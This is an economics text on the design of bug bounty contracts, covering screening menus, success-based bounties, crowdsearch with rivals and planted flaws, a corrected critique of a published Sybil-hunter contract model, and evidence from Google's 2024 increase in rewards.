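Types can also share a task because tasks come in whole units, even when virtual costs are in the right order. In one of Francetich and Schipper's examples, three equally common types have virtual unit costs of 1, 3 and 5. The fiftieth unit is worth 5.5 to the principal and the fifty-first only 0.5, so all three types get a task of 50. In this example, the value of an extra unit falls by 5 with each unit added. If it never falls by more than 1, and the shares of the types are log-concave, each type gets a different task.

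Rounding rewards to larger sums causes more trouble. Suppose a programme with three equally common hunters pays only in multiples of $5,000. The best menu, with tasks of 11, 9 and 7, works only if the top reward exceeds the middle one by between 2 and 4, and no multiple of 5 is in that range. If the principal rounds rewards of 27, 25 and 21 up to 30, 25 and 25, hunter 2 takes the easiest task, nobody does the middle one, and the principal earns 110.5 instead of 125.5.

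The principal does better by choosing the difficulties and the round-number payments together. If difficulties must be whole numbers, its best menu pays 15 for difficulty 5 and 25 for difficulty 10. Hunters 1 and 2 both choose the harder contract, hunter 3 chooses the easier one, and the principal earns 122.5.

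## When only the first valid finding is paid

The reward schedules so far pay hunters for completed work, whatever they find. Most bug bounties pay only the first hunter to submit a valid report of a given flaw. Paying only for success changes which schedule is cheapest, even when each task has only one hunter.

### Paying for success

Let p_j(α) be the chance that type j finds a flaw in a search of difficulty α, and let b be the bounty for finding it. The hunter bears the cost of the search either way, so the contract is worth

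p_j(α) b − C_j(α).

The same bounty is therefore worth more to a hunter who succeeds more often. Take a strong hunter 1 and a weak hunter 2, with money in thousands of dollars:

| | Easy task: cost, chance of success | Hard task: cost, chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Hunter 1 | 1, 0.8 | 6, 0.5 |
| Hunter 2 | 2, 0.5 | 15, 0.2 |

Hunter 2 succeeds at the easy task half the time, so the bounty must be 4 to cover the hunter's cost of 2. Hunter 1 would expect to earn 0.8 × 4 − 1 = 2.2 from the same contract. The effort-based formula includes only the difference in cost and gives a rent of 1. The other 1.2 arises because hunter 1's chance of collecting the bounty of 4 is 0.3 higher. To keep hunter 1 on the hard task, the principal must offer 16.4, since 0.5 × 16.4 − 6 = 2.2. If the rent were 1, a bounty of 14 would be enough.

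Adding two hunters' IC conditions no longer cancels the rewards, because the easy bounty is worth 3.2 to hunter 1 and 2 to hunter 2. The principal also can no longer raise every reward by the same amount without changing anyone's choice. If both bounties rise by 1, hunter 1 switches to the easy task, expecting 3 from it and 2.7 from the hard one.

There is still only one cheapest list of bounties, if any list works. Dividing type j's IC condition by its chance of success on its own task gives

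b_j ≥ [C_j(α_j) − C_j(α_k)] / p_j(α_j) + [p_j(α_k) / p_j(α_j)] b_k.

Lowering b_k can only relax this condition. So, as in the earlier proof, if two lists of bounties work, the list that takes the lower bounty for each type also works.

If the principal can verify that a search took place, it can pay hunter 2 a flat fee of 2 instead of a bounty. Hunter 1 would gain only 1 by taking that contract, so the hard bounty falls to 14. Sometimes a fee removes the rent altogether. *Simple contracts with adverse selection and moral hazard* (Gottlieb and Moreira, 2022) gives an example in which type A succeeds two-thirds of the time at a cost of 1 and type B succeeds one-third of the time at a cost of 2/3. The principal offers a choice between a flat fee of 2/3 and a bounty of 3/2. Type B takes the fee, type A takes the bounty, and both break even. If the principal could not verify the search, both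 would take the fee and do nothing.

### When effort is hidden too

A bounty discourages hunters from doing nothing, but it may not make them search thoroughly. Suppose hunter 1 can secretly do a lighter search for the hard flaw, which costs 1 and succeeds a quarter of the time. At a bounty of 16.4, hunter 1 expects to net 3.1 from the light search and 2.2 from the thorough one. The bounty must rise to 20 before the thorough search pays as well as the light one, and hunter 1 then expects to net 4 from either.

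The principal could recover some of this by charging hunter 1 an entry fee of 1.8. Hunter 1 would be left with 2.2 and would still choose the thorough search, because the fee is the same for either search. Bounty programmes usually can't charge people for looking, although some ask for deposits. Economists use the term "limited liability" for the rule that payments can only go from the principal to the worker.

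Hidden effort also makes it unreliable to check only neighbouring types. Gottlieb and Moreira (2013), in *Simultaneous Adverse Selection and Moral Hazard*, point out that a skilled worker who slacks may succeed as often as a much less skilled one who works hard. The skilled worker can then pass for that distant type, so incentive conditions between distant types may also bind.

### When a single bounty is best

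With hidden types, hidden effort and limited liability, the best menu may contain just one contract. Gottlieb and Moreira (2022) prove this for workers who care only about their average earnings, when there are two possible outcomes, such as finding a particular flaw or not.

Any contract for such a flaw consists of a fixed payment and a bonus for finding it. If all the bonuses in a menu are smaller than the flaw's worth to the principal, the principal can delete every contract except the one with the largest bonus without being worse off. Every hunter will still accept, because payments can't be negative and a hunter can always do nothing. If hunters worked as before, the principal would pay them no more than before, since each could already have taken the remaining contract and chose the one that paid best. The larger bonus also makes hunters more likely to succeed, and each extra success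 is worth more to the principal than the bonus. The best single contract has no fixed payment, so it is an ordinary bounty.

This result can fail if hunters bear an unavoidable cost once they accept a contract, or if there are three or more outcomes, especially when hunters specialise. In the smallest version of one of Gottlieb and Moreira's examples, a search may turn up a web flaw, a mobile flaw or nothing. Without effort, a hunter finds nothing half the time and each kind of flaw a quarter of the time. Effort costs 0.5 and raises a web specialist's chance of finding a web flaw to a half, leaving a quarter each for a mobile flaw and nothing. For a mobile specialist, effort costs the same but raises the chance of a mobile flaw to a half instead.

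The best menu lets each hunter choose between a contract that pays 2 for a web flaw and one that pays 2 for a mobile flaw. Each hunter expects to receive 1. A single contract would have to pay 2 for either flaw to motivate both specialists, and each would expect to receive 1.5.

In this setting, a posted table of bounties by severity is a single contract, because it sets one payment for each outcome and applies to everyone. A menu would contain several tables, and each hunter would have to pick one before searching.

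Finding the best menu can be computationally hard. *Contracts under Moral Hazard and Adverse Selection* (Guruganesh, Schneider and Wang, 2020) studies a principal who sees only outcomes, while the worker's type affects how likely each outcome is. If the principal knew the type, it could find the best contract quickly by solving one linear program per action. When types are hidden, no fast algorithm can guarantee a profit arbitrarily close to that of the best menu or the best single contract, unless P = NP.

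Castiglioni, Marchesi and Gatti (2022), in *Designing Menus of Contracts Efficiently*, strengthen this result for menus. They show that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best menu's profit, even with only four outcomes. The problem is easy with two outcomes or a small, fixed number of types. It is also easier if the principal can use lotteries, where a hunter states a type and the principal draws the payment table at random and announces it before the hunter starts. The paper gives a fast method that comes as close as desired to the best menu of lotteries.

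The 2020 paper left open whether a single contract could always earn a fixed fraction of the best menu's profit. *The Power of Menus in Contract Design* (Guruganesh, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) shows that it cannot. The menu's advantage can grow at least in proportion to the number of possible actions, or to the logarithm of the number of types. These are worst cases, and a bounty programme with a few types and severity levels is probably far from them.

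### Who searches when there are rivals

If only the first valid report earns the bounty, each hunter has to guess how many others are looking. *Crowdsearch* (Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Pitsuwan, 2023) models this with n hunters who each decide whether to search for a single flaw. Each hunter knows their own search cost but only the distribution of everyone else's. A hunter who searches finds the flaw with probability q, and one of the finders, chosen at random, receives the prize V.

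In every equilibrium, hunters search only if their cost is below some threshold. Under the paper's conditions for a unique equilibrium, everyone uses the same threshold c*. A hunter whose cost is exactly c* must break even, so

c* = V × P / (n F(c*)),

where F(c*) is the share of hunters with costs below c* and P is the chance that at least one hunter finds the flaw. The fraction is the chance that a searcher wins the prize, because all searchers are equally likely to win and their expected number is n F(c*).

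A larger crowd lowers the threshold and may never make success certain. In one example the prize is $1,000, a searcher finds the flaw half the time, and costs are spread evenly over a range:

| Hunters invited | Chance of finding the flaw, costs $0 to $1,000 | Chance of finding the flaw, costs $250 to $1,250 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 77.7% | 48.4% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 74.0% |
| 1,000 | 99.99% | 79.0% |
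| No limit | 100% | 79.7% |

In the last column, searching costs every hunter at least $250. As the number of hunters grows, only those with costs close to $250 still search, and their expected number approaches 3.19. On average, they spend a total of about $797 and receive the same amount, since the principal pays $1,000 with a probability of 79.7%. If more hunters searched, they would lose money on average.

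Competition therefore removes the information rent in a very large crowd, but the principal in effect pays for several people to do the same search. If the flaw is worth $10,000 to the principal, the paper's formula for a very large crowd gives a best prize of about $1,580, at which hunters find the flaw 95% of the time. Raising that chance further would cost the principal more than it is worth.

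Inviting more hunters can reduce the chance of success. In another of Gersbach and colleagues' examples, nearly all hunters have costs close to the prize, and any hunter who searches is certain to find the flaw. The chance that someone finds it is 31.1% with two hunters, 29.2% with three and slightly lower with four, then rises again from five onwards. It falls at first because each new rival lowers the cost threshold for searching, and the share of hunters below it drops sharply. With most cost distributions, this problem disappears if the flaw is hard enough to find.

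Hunters may also differ in how often they succeed. If these success rates are public, the better hunters search even at costs that would deter the others. Admitting only the hunters with the best records can raise or lower the chance of finding the flaw, because it changes both the quality of the searchers and their number.

For a given total of prize money, a single prize attracts the most searchers. If that total is too high, the principal may still earn more by splitting it. Suppose two hunters have search costs spread evenly between 0 and 1, each is certain to find a flaw worth 2 if they search, and the prize money totals 1. The principal earns 0.89 with one prize and 0.96 with prizes of 3/4 and 1/4, but a smaller single prize of about 0.86 would also earn 0.96.

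### Paid searchers and planted flaws

The principal could also pay an expert to search regardless of what the crowd does. The expert may find the flaw but also discourages others from looking. Gersbach and colleagues show that an expert who is not good enough can lower the overall chance of success. In the example where a third hunter lowers the chance from 31.1% to 29.2%, an expert of a certain low ability has exactly the same effect. An expert who always finds the flaw makes success certain.

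The principal can also attract searchers by planting a flaw and offering a prize for finding it. In *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* (Gersbach, Pitsuwan and Blieske, 2024), the planted flaw has no value to the principal. Hunters who come for the prize may also find real flaws.

In one example, a real flaw exists with probability 1/2 and is worth $2,000 to the principal. A hunter who searches finds it half the time. There are two hunters, with search costs spread evenly between $0 and $1,000, and the principal can promise at most $500 in prizes. If the principal offers the whole $500 for the real flaw, a hunter searches only if their cost is below about $121, and the principal's expected profit is $88.

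Now suppose it plants a flaw that every searcher finds, and offers about $160 for the planted flaw and $340 for the real one. The threshold rises to $222 and the profit to $111. If the real flaw exists, the chance that someone finds it rises from 12% to 21%.

The planted flaw helps because the limit applies to the prizes promised, not to the average amount paid. A prize for a flaw that may not exist, and that a searcher may miss, gives hunters little reason to start. In this example, a principal who could promise at least $941 would not need a planted flaw. Planting is most useful when real flaws are likely or valuable and the budget is small. One planted flaw is always enough, because the principal does best to put all the money for planted flaws on the one that is easiest to find. *Decentralized Attack Search and the Design of Bug Bounty Schemes* (Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Pitsuwan, 2023)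 adds that planting a flaw only some of the time may be better, because it limits the payments.

The principal also has to convince hunters that the planted flaw exists. It could leave the details with a notary or publish a cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope that the principal can open later but can't alter. A zero-knowledge proof could show at the start that a flaw exists without revealing where it is, but this is still difficult for real software.

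### Racing against attackers

Some rivals may not want the bounty. *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang, 2024) models a race between n expert hunters, l non-experts and m attackers. Attackers look only for severe flaws, and non-experts only for minor ones. Experts could look for both, but in the main case they concentrate on severe flaws.

The firm moves first and chooses when to release its software and how much to pay for a severe flaw and for a minor one. The hunters and attackers then choose how hard to search. If a severe flaw remains, an expert's or attacker's chance of finding it first is

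[1 / (n + m)] × (1 + own effort − average effort of the others).

An expert who wins gets the severe bounty b_s plus a gain in reputation r, and an attacker who wins gets G. If K is the probability that the released software contains a severe flaw, and effort e costs c e²/2, each expert chooses the effort K(r + b_s) / [(n + m)c], and each attacker chooses KG / [(n + m)c]. (The paper allows c to differ between experts and attackers.) A higher bounty therefore makes experts work harder and win more often, so attackers win less often.

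If L is the firm's loss when an attacker wins, the best severe bounty is

b_s = ½ (L + G − r) − c (n + m)(n + m − 1) / (2mK).

The best bounty for a minor flaw is half the firm's cost if a user finds the flaw instead. The best bounty for a severe flaw rises with the firm's loss and the attackers' gain, and falls when experts gain more reputation from a report.

Suppose there are 5 experts and 10 attackers, with K = 1/2 and c = 2. A breach costs the firm $150,000 and brings the attacker $40,000, and a report earns an expert reputation worth $10,000. Without a bounty, attackers find an existing flaw first 79% of the time. The best bounty, $48,000, lowers this to 60%.

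The paper's second proposition is that a firm whose best bounties are positive earns more with a programme than without one. This follows almost directly from the assumptions. The number of hunters is fixed and the model includes no cost for running the programme or checking reports, so the firm could set both bounties to zero and be no worse off than without a programme. The third proposition is that a firm with a programme releases its software earlier and with more flaws, because the programme makes each remaining flaw less costly to the firm. The paper does not settle whether users gain from this.

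Gal-Or and colleagues also work out how many experts to invite to a private programme, and find that the best number depends only on the number of attackers:

n = [√(9m² − 10m + 1) − (m − 1)] / 4.

For 10 attackers this gives about 5 experts, but under the paper's own profit function the firm does better by inviting more. Experts cost nothing to invite in this model, and each one reduces the attackers' chance of being first. In the example above, inviting 10 experts instead of 5 lowers the best bounty to $14,000 and the attackers' share of wins to 55%. The firm's expected cost from severe flaws falls from about $54,000 to $45,000.

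The paper's main version uses the difference between efforts, and a hunter's best effort does not depend on how hard the others work. An appendix uses the ratio instead, and a higher bounty then also makes attackers search less.

Oyama, Kamba and Ota (2026), in *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era*, question whether bounty hunters and attackers look for the same flaws. They cite RAND's finding that two parties rarely discover the same vulnerability within a short time, with an overlap of under 1% at 90 days but about 40% over 14 years. If the overlap is small, bounties do less to keep flaws out of attackers' hands than the race model implies.

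### IR and IC when others matter

With rivals, a contract for task k is worth

π_j(k) b_k − C_j(α_k)

to type j, where π_j(k) is the chance of being first with a valid report. That chance depends on who else chooses the task. IR and IC therefore no longer depend only on the menu and the hunter's own costs.

In the earlier example, the easy task has a bounty of 4 and the hard one has a bounty of 16.4. Ignoring hidden effort, suppose a second hunter of type 1 arrives, hunters succeed independently, and two who find the same flaw are equally likely to report it first. If both strong hunters take the hard task, each has a 0.375 chance of the bounty and expects a net gain of only 0.15. Either could expect a net gain of 1.4 by switching to the easy task, even with hunter 2 already there. If one switches, hunter 2's chance of the easy bounty falls from 0.5 to 0.3, and hunter 2 quits rather than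 lose 0.8 on average.

A menu that satisfied every condition with one strong hunter thus violates IC with two, and the weak hunter then drops out. To keep both strong hunters on the hard task, the principal must raise that task's bounty to about 19.7. Each strong hunter then expects to be paid 7.4, down from 8.2, because a rival on the easy task makes switching less attractive. Unlike the cheapest rewards for completed work, the cheapest bounties depend on how many hunters of each type take part.

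Individual rationality (IR) can also determine how many hunters take part. Oyama and colleagues extend the race model so that experts join until the last one just covers the cost of participating. In their main example, raising this cost from 0.1285 to 0.175 in the model's units while holding the bounty fixed reduces the number of experts from about 26 to 9. Each remaining expert searches harder and wins more often, but together they find fewer flaws before the attackers do.

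Hunters can also move between programmes, so the value of refusing one menu depends on how crowded the others are. In *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (2026), well-meaning and malicious hackers whose skills are private choose which system to search, and the first to find a flaw wins that system. Gersbach and colleagues cite a 2009 model by DiPalantino and Vojnovic in which people with private skills choose among contests, and the most skilled compete for the largest rewards. Hunters can therefore sort themselves by skill even when they compete, if the larger bounties make up for stronger rivals.

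A principal can restore the simpler conditions by assigning each component to one hunter or by paying a fee for verified work. Assigning components this way gives up the chance that a second hunter finds what the first one missed, and paying a fee works only if the principal can observe the work.

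## A published bounty-hunter contract, checked step by step

At a blockchain conference in Pisa in 2025, Luo and colleagues proposed contracts that use the minimal schedule for a real kind of bounty programme. The hunters in it expose Sybil attackers, people who pose as many users in a token giveaway. The reward formula is correct under two assumptions that the paper does not state, but much of the argument around it needs correcting.

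They followed the example of LayerZero, a firm that gave away tokens in 2024. According to LayerZero's *Addressing Sybil Activity*, attackers had 14 days to report themselves. LayerZero would then publish its own list of attackers and open a bounty. If a report succeeded, the attacker would get nothing and the hunter would get 10% of the tokens the attacker would have received. The Defiant's *LayerZero Labs Identifies 800,000 Potential Sybil Addresses in Public List* adds that each report had to cover at least 20 addresses, and that LayerZero paid only the first eligible reporter of an address.

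### Four stages

LayerZero offered every hunter the same rate. Luo and colleagues replace it with a menu, in a game with four stages:

1. The organiser announces what share of their tokens attackers may keep if they report themselves.
2. Each attacker decides whether to do so.
3. The organiser offers the bounty hunters a menu of contracts, each with a task of difficulty α_j and a reward r_j.
4. Each hunter picks a contract.

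A hunter of type j bears a cost of c_j α + d_j, where d_j is a fixed cost, and detects attackers with probability σ(θ_j − γα). Here θ_j is the hunter's detection ability, γ is positive, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. The organiser knows that there is exactly one hunter of each type, but doesn't know each hunter's type.

The first two stages affect the contracts only through the number of attackers left to find, but they have a separate problem. Suppose attackers may keep 40% of their tokens if they confess, and the chance of getting caught is 30% plus half the share of attackers who confess. Attackers do better by confessing once that share reaches 60%, so the stable outcomes are that everybody confesses or nobody does. Luo and colleagues treat the 60% threshold as the share who will confess. Letting attackers keep half their tokens lowers the threshold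 to 40%, so the formula for the best offer assumes that a more generous offer brings fewer confessions.

### The reward formula

For any list of tasks, Lemma 1 gives the cheapest rewards, which are the minimal schedule. Each type receives its own cost plus the rent that the weaker types' tasks create. The proof correctly shows, by the standard induction from the weakest hunter upwards, that no other workable list of rewards is as cheap.

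The proof does not show that the schedule works. That requires single crossing, and better types must be able to do the weakest type's task at no greater total cost. With linear costs, single crossing means c_1 < c_2 < … < c_J. But Luo and colleagues rank hunters by detection ability, and their model does not link ability to cost.

Suppose hunter 1 is the better detector but has a unit cost of 2, while hunter 2 has a unit cost of 1. If hunter 1 is assigned a task of 6 and hunter 2 a task of 2, with no fixed costs, the formula gives rewards of 10 and 2. Hunter 1 would lose 2 on the harder task, and hunter 2 would gain 4 by taking it. No other rewards would make each hunter prefer the assigned task, because the hunter with the lower unit cost has the easier one.

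Similar contracts are common in research on wireless networks and crowdsensing (collecting data from many people's phones). In *REAP* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2017), users add random noise to their data to protect their privacy, and a platform pays them to add less. The "task" is the amount of privacy a user gives up, and the user's secret type is how much they mind giving it up. The payment formula is the same, but *REAP* makes the ranking of unit costs explicit.

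Duan, Gao and Huang (2011), in *Contract-Based Cooperative Spectrum Sharing*, study the owner of a radio band who gives other devices airtime in exchange for relaying the owner's signal. They solve the problem in reverse, fixing the rewards and finding the most work the owner can ask for in return, and this solution is also unique.

### The feasibility conditions

Lemma 2 lists three conditions that are meant to be equivalent to IR and IC together:

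- (a) The weakest type does not lose by accepting its contract.
- (b) Neither tasks nor rewards rise from type 1 to type J.
- (c) For every pair of neighbours, r_{j+1} − C_j(α_{j+1}) ≤ r_j − C_j(α_j) ≤ r_{j+1} − C_{j+1}(α_{j+1}).

The left half of (c) is correct and keeps type j from taking the contract of type j+1. The right half requires U_j ≤ U_{j+1}, so a better hunter could never have a larger surplus than a worse one. In the running example, with tasks of 10, 6 and 2, the rewards from Lemma 1 leave the hunters with surpluses of 8, 2 and 0, which violates this condition. The two halves can hold together only if type j+1's task costs type j at least as much as it costs type j+1. If better hunters always have strictly lower costs, no menu with a real task for every type can satisfy (c).

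The right half should read

r_j − C_{j+1}(α_j) ≤ r_{j+1} − C_{j+1}(α_{j+1}),

which keeps type j+1 from taking type j's contract. The error comes from a sign. When Luo and colleagues multiply an inequality by −1, they forget to change the sign of the cost terms. For hunters 1 and 2, the gap between the rewards can be at most 8, but their version gives −8. Later in the same proof they use the correct condition, so this looks like a slip rather than a misunderstanding. Duan and colleagues have the same three-part result with a correct third condition.

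The proof that every type accepts its contract is also wrong. Luo and colleagues argue that type j earns at least as much as type J because r_j ≥ r_J and C_j(α_j) ≤ C_J(α_J). The second inequality compares the costs of two different tasks and can be false. Here, hunter 1's cost for its own task is 10, while hunter 3's is only 6. Zhang and colleagues avoid this error by using the correct argument given earlier, which compares both hunters on the weakest type's contract.

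Luo and colleagues extend the result from neighbouring types to all pairs by saying only that it follows "by induction". The chaining argument given earlier proves this, but it needs single crossing. Their claim that better hunters must get tasks at least as hard as weaker hunters' also needs single crossing, and they support it only by saying that a better hunter with an easier task "may prefer" the weaker hunter's contract. Lemma 2 is true once (c) is corrected and the two cost assumptions are added.

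### An objective that rewards overpaying

The organiser in the model wants to minimise the number of undetected attackers divided by the total rewards. This objective conflicts with the purpose of Lemma 1, because paying more improves the score. Suppose 20 attackers remain undetected and the rewards total 38, for a score of 0.53. If the organiser pays each of the three hunters 10 more, no hunter behaves differently and the same 20 attackers remain undetected, but the score improves to 0.29. An organiser with this objective would never choose the cheapest rewards.

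Luo and colleagues insert the cheapest rewards anyway and then look for the tasks that minimise the score. Harder tasks now raise the bill, and that too can improve the score, although a harder task in this model only makes detection less likely. Consider a single hunter with θ = 5, γ = 1, a unit cost of 1 and no fixed cost:

| Difficulty | Chance of detection | Share undetected divided by reward |
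|---|---|---|
| 1.02 | 98% | 0.018 |
| 6.75 | 15% | 0.126 |
| 100 | practically zero | 0.010 |

The best-scoring task is the one at which the hunter finds nobody. A more sensible objective, such as minimising the harm from undetected attackers plus the rewards, would not fix the menu, because the organiser would then give every hunter a task of difficulty zero, which is both the cheapest and the most likely to succeed. The model would need to include some reason for the organiser to want difficult tasks, for instance that the best-hidden attackers also take the most tokens.

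### The algorithm for choosing tasks

Algorithm 4 searches for the best tasks numerically. It takes the total bill to be the sum of (J − j + 1) c_j α_j, which does not follow from Lemma 1. Under Lemma 1, one more unit of difficulty for type m raises the bill by that type's virtual unit cost, which with one hunter of each type is

c_m + (m − 1)(c_m − c_{m−1}).

With unit costs of 1, 2 and 3, the two versions give:

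| Cost of one more unit of difficulty | Hunter 1 | Hunter 2 | Hunter 3 | Total bill for tasks 10, 6, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lemma 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 38 |
| Algorithm 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 60 |

The factor J − j + 1 counts type j and all the weaker types, but the rents that depend on type j's task are those of the stronger types. Algorithm 4 also leaves out the fixed costs. Zhang and colleagues' general formula for these coefficients gives 1, 3 and 5 when there is one user of each type.

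The algorithm sets easier tasks for hunters with larger coefficients, so the wrong coefficients make hunter 2's task easier than hunter 3's. If hunter 2's detection ability θ exceeds hunter 3's by about 0.29 or less, no trial value puts their tasks in the required order, and the algorithm never stops.

The algorithm has two further faults that would remain even with the right coefficients. The equation it solves for each task has two solutions, one with a chance of detection above a half and one below. The algorithm always takes the lower one, which is a local maximum of the score it is meant to minimise. For the single hunter above, it would pick the difficulty of 6.75, which has a worse score than any nearby difficulty.

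The algorithm also starts from a guess at the final score and stops as soon as the tasks are in order, without checking that the guess was right. With only one hunter, the tasks are always in order, so the first guess determines the answer. A guess of 0.1 gives a difficulty of 7.06, and a guess of 0.2 gives 5.96.

A small simulation would probably have exposed these problems, but Luo and colleagues did not simulate the contract stage or test it on data. Their data describe 198 reported groups of attackers at LayerZero and 150 at Hop Protocol, another crypto service. They estimate that 104 of the Hop groups would have made a profit if nobody had caught them. They have no data on what hunters' searches cost or how often hunters succeed.

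Zhang and colleagues simulated their contracts with 200 users of 20 types and found that the types they plotted did best with the contracts designed for them. This checks the algebra but is little evidence about real people, since the simulated users' payoffs come from the same formula as the contracts.

### Pay that depends on detection

In the game, a hunter receives a share of the tokens that the exposed attackers would have taken, and r_j is the average value of that payment. Luo and colleagues set the share using type j's chance of detection. They then assume in their IC condition that any hunter who takes the contract would receive r_j on average, but a better hunter would collect more often, as with other bounties for success.

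With γ = 0.5, θ_1 = 5, θ_2 = 3, and the running example's tasks of 10 and 6 and rewards of 18 and 14, each hunter has an even chance of success at their own task, so the middle contract must pay 28 for a success. Hunter 1 would succeed at the middle task 88% of the time, for an expected payment of 24.7. Subtracting the cost of 6 leaves 18.7, compared with 8 from the harder contract. Hunter 1 therefore switches, although the rewards satisfy IC as Luo and colleagues define it.

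The model also divides the remaining attackers evenly among the hunters, so nobody competes for a finding, whereas hunters at LayerZero had to race for each address.

### When the organiser knows how many hunters of each type there are

The assumption of exactly one hunter of each type lets the organiser detect lies. If two hunters claim to be type 2, one of them must be lying. The organiser could use this to avoid paying most of the information rent.

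Suppose the organiser asks the three hunters in the running example to state their types. If all three claims differ, the organiser gives each hunter the task for the type they claimed and pays them that type's cost plus $100. If two hunters claim the same type, the organiser replaces all the jobs with tiny ones. It prices these so that each hunter makes the most profit on the job for their true type, but that profit is small, and no hunter could make as much as $100 on any of them.

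A hunter who lies alone then gets a tiny job and less than $100. Hunters 1 and 2 can't swap claims either, because Hunter 2 would be paid $10,100 for a task that costs $20,000 to do, and would rather tell the truth and trigger the tiny jobs. The only stable set of claims is the true one, and the organiser pays $28,300 instead of $38,000. Lemma 1 therefore gives the cheapest schedule only if each hunter's pay must depend on that hunter's choice alone.

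Boukouras and Koufopoulos (2016) prove a general version of this result in *Efficient allocations in economies with asymmetric information*. If everyone knows the exact number of people of each type, single crossing holds, and people of the same type get the same treatment, then some scheme makes honesty the unique equilibrium and achieves an efficient outcome.

They warn that the punishment must not be too harsh. Suppose the organiser instead fined every hunter $15,000 whenever two claims coincided, and registered hunters could not withdraw. Hunter 1 could claim to be type 2 and make about $6,000. Hunter 2 would then claim to be type 1 and lose about $10,000, because telling the truth would mean paying the fine. All three claims would differ, so the organiser would not detect the lies.

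The organiser also has to carry out its threat. Hamilton and Slutsky (2013), in *Optimal Income Tax Schedules under Action Revelation*, discuss the same difficulty for a government that knows how many people there are of each ability. Thomas Piketty showed in 1993 that such a government could achieve any outcome it could achieve if it knew each person's type, but it may have to threaten people with allocations that it would not want to carry out. After two hunters make the same claim, the organiser still wants the real work done and may be tempted to offer the ordinary menu of 18, 14 and 6. If hunter 1 expects this, he can claim to be type 2 and make a profit of 8, so he earns a rent again.

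Duan and colleagues show another way to use exact numbers of each type. In their model, the band owner does as well as if it could see every device's type, because it makes an offer only to the best type. This leaves no rent, since rents come from the tasks of weaker types. Likewise, if hunter 1 could do all 18 units of work at the same unit cost, the organiser could buy them all for 18. An owner who knows only the probability of each type can't rely on this, because there may be no device of the best type to accept the offer.

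Real programmes are usually in that weaker position. Zhang and colleagues suggest estimating the mix of types from surveys or past behaviour, which gives approximate shares rather than an exact count. Counting registered hunters could also give the wrong number if some of them, like the attackers they are looking for, sign up under several names.

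## What reward tables do in practice

Bounty programmes usually post a table of rewards and wait for reports, rather than asking hunters to pick a contract. In May 2024 the table for Google's main programme had a row for each kind of flaw and a column for each kind of target. Remote code execution, a flaw that lets an attacker run commands on the company's servers, paid $31,337 on most Google applications and between $1,337 and $5,000 on low-priority ones. A flaw that let an attacker run code in a user's browser paid $7,500 on an application that could expose someone's Google account, and $100 on a low-priority one.

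### A menu of findings

A reward table is a menu of rewards for findings. The first hunter to report a given flaw gets the same reward regardless of skill, and hunters sort themselves by choosing which flaws to look for.

As in the theory, the gaps between rewards matter. Remote code execution paid the same $31,337 in three of the table's four columns. A hunter who could find such a flaw in either a sensitive or an ordinary application had no financial reason to try the sensitive one if it was harder to break.

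The idea of an "own contract" fits reward tables less well. A hunter can report flaws in several cells of the table, or search for a month and report nothing, and Google doesn't intend a particular cell for each hunter.

Rewards also follow the value of the finding, whereas the minimal schedule bases them on hunters' costs. A flaw that took an afternoon to find pays as much as one that took a month, if both would do the same damage. This has some merit, because hunters paid the full value of every finding would weigh the whole gain against their own costs and choose the efficient task, though the company would keep none of the gain. Paying a fraction of the value keeps the rewards in the right order, but they may be too low for anyone to try the hardest targets.

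The amounts in reward tables are often only maxima. At Google, a security engineer first checks the report and a panel then votes on it, usually within two or three weeks. The panel may decide that the flaw is a duplicate or that the product is working as intended. So the r_j in a hunter's IR condition is a guess about what reviewers will decide.

Hunters also work for reputation. Sridhar and Ng (2021) note in *Hacking for good* that finding flaws in well-known companies can impress employers and other hackers. Because hunters gain this credit on top of the reward, a well-known company might be able to pay less. Fame may not help much, though. In their data, a programme at the 75th percentile for Twitter followers received only about 0.09 more valid reports a month than one at the 25th.

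### Google's rise in 2024

In July 2024 Google raised its maximum reward for remote code execution from $31,337 to $101,010 on its most sensitive applications and to $75,000 on ordinary ones. The maximum for the lowest-priority applications stayed at $5,000. Because some rewards rose much more than others, the change is a natural experiment, and a group of researchers has analysed the results.

Their data, from January 2023 to December 2024, cover 927 distinct flaws that 487 hunters reported to the main programme. They left out flaws from research grants and in-person events, which Google often aims at top hunters. For comparison, they used two Google programmes whose reward tables had not changed, one for open-source software and one for abuse of Google's products.

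Hunters reported 35.4 flaws a month before the change and 48.3 after it, a rise of 37%. In the comparison programmes, reports rose by 11%, from 14.9 to 16.5, which could easily be chance.

The rise of 12.9 flaws a month is statistically significant (95% confidence interval 3.9 to 22.0), but the count might have been growing anyway. To check, the researchers fitted separate trend lines to the months before and after the change. They tested for a jump between the lines at the date of the change (a regression discontinuity design) and for a change in slope (a regression kink design). Neither the estimated jump of 10.1 flaws a month (interval −8.0 to 28.2) nor the change in slope was distinguishable from zero. A further test did reject a single trend line for the whole period, so something probably changed, but the data do not clearly show that the rewards caused it.

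The results are stronger for the most valuable flaws. Tier 0 covers flaws in the most sensitive domains or with global impact, and reviewers mark reports of exceptional quality as high merit. The table below shows how the number of flaws and the average reward changed. The elasticity is the percentage change in flaws divided by the percentage change in the average reward.

| Flaws | Change in number per month | Change in average reward | Elasticity (95% interval) |
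|---|---|---|---|
| All | +37% | +177% | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.45) |
| High or critical severity | +55% | +230% | 0.24 (0.08 to 0.58) |
| High merit | +211% | +157% | 1.34 (0.36 to 5.39) |
| Tier 0 | about +900% | about +124% | 7.24 (2.20 to 32.44) |

The Tier 0 elasticity is so large because hunters had reported almost no such flaws before. The monthly averages imply about 6 in the 18 months before the change and 20 in the 6 months after it, a rise of 3 a month. The estimated jump at the date of the change was 2.3 a month (p = 0.028), which the researchers consider the closest they come to causal evidence. The direction of the effect seems fairly reliable, but 26 flaws are too few to estimate its size with much precision. The interval for high-merit reports also includes values well below 1.

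Another weakness of the elasticities is that the average reward depends on which flaws hunters report as well as on the reward table. In the comparison programmes, the average reward rose by 76% although Google had not changed their tables. If the higher rewards in the main programme attracted better flaws, the average rose partly for that reason, and the elasticity for all flaws understates how strongly hunters responded to the table.

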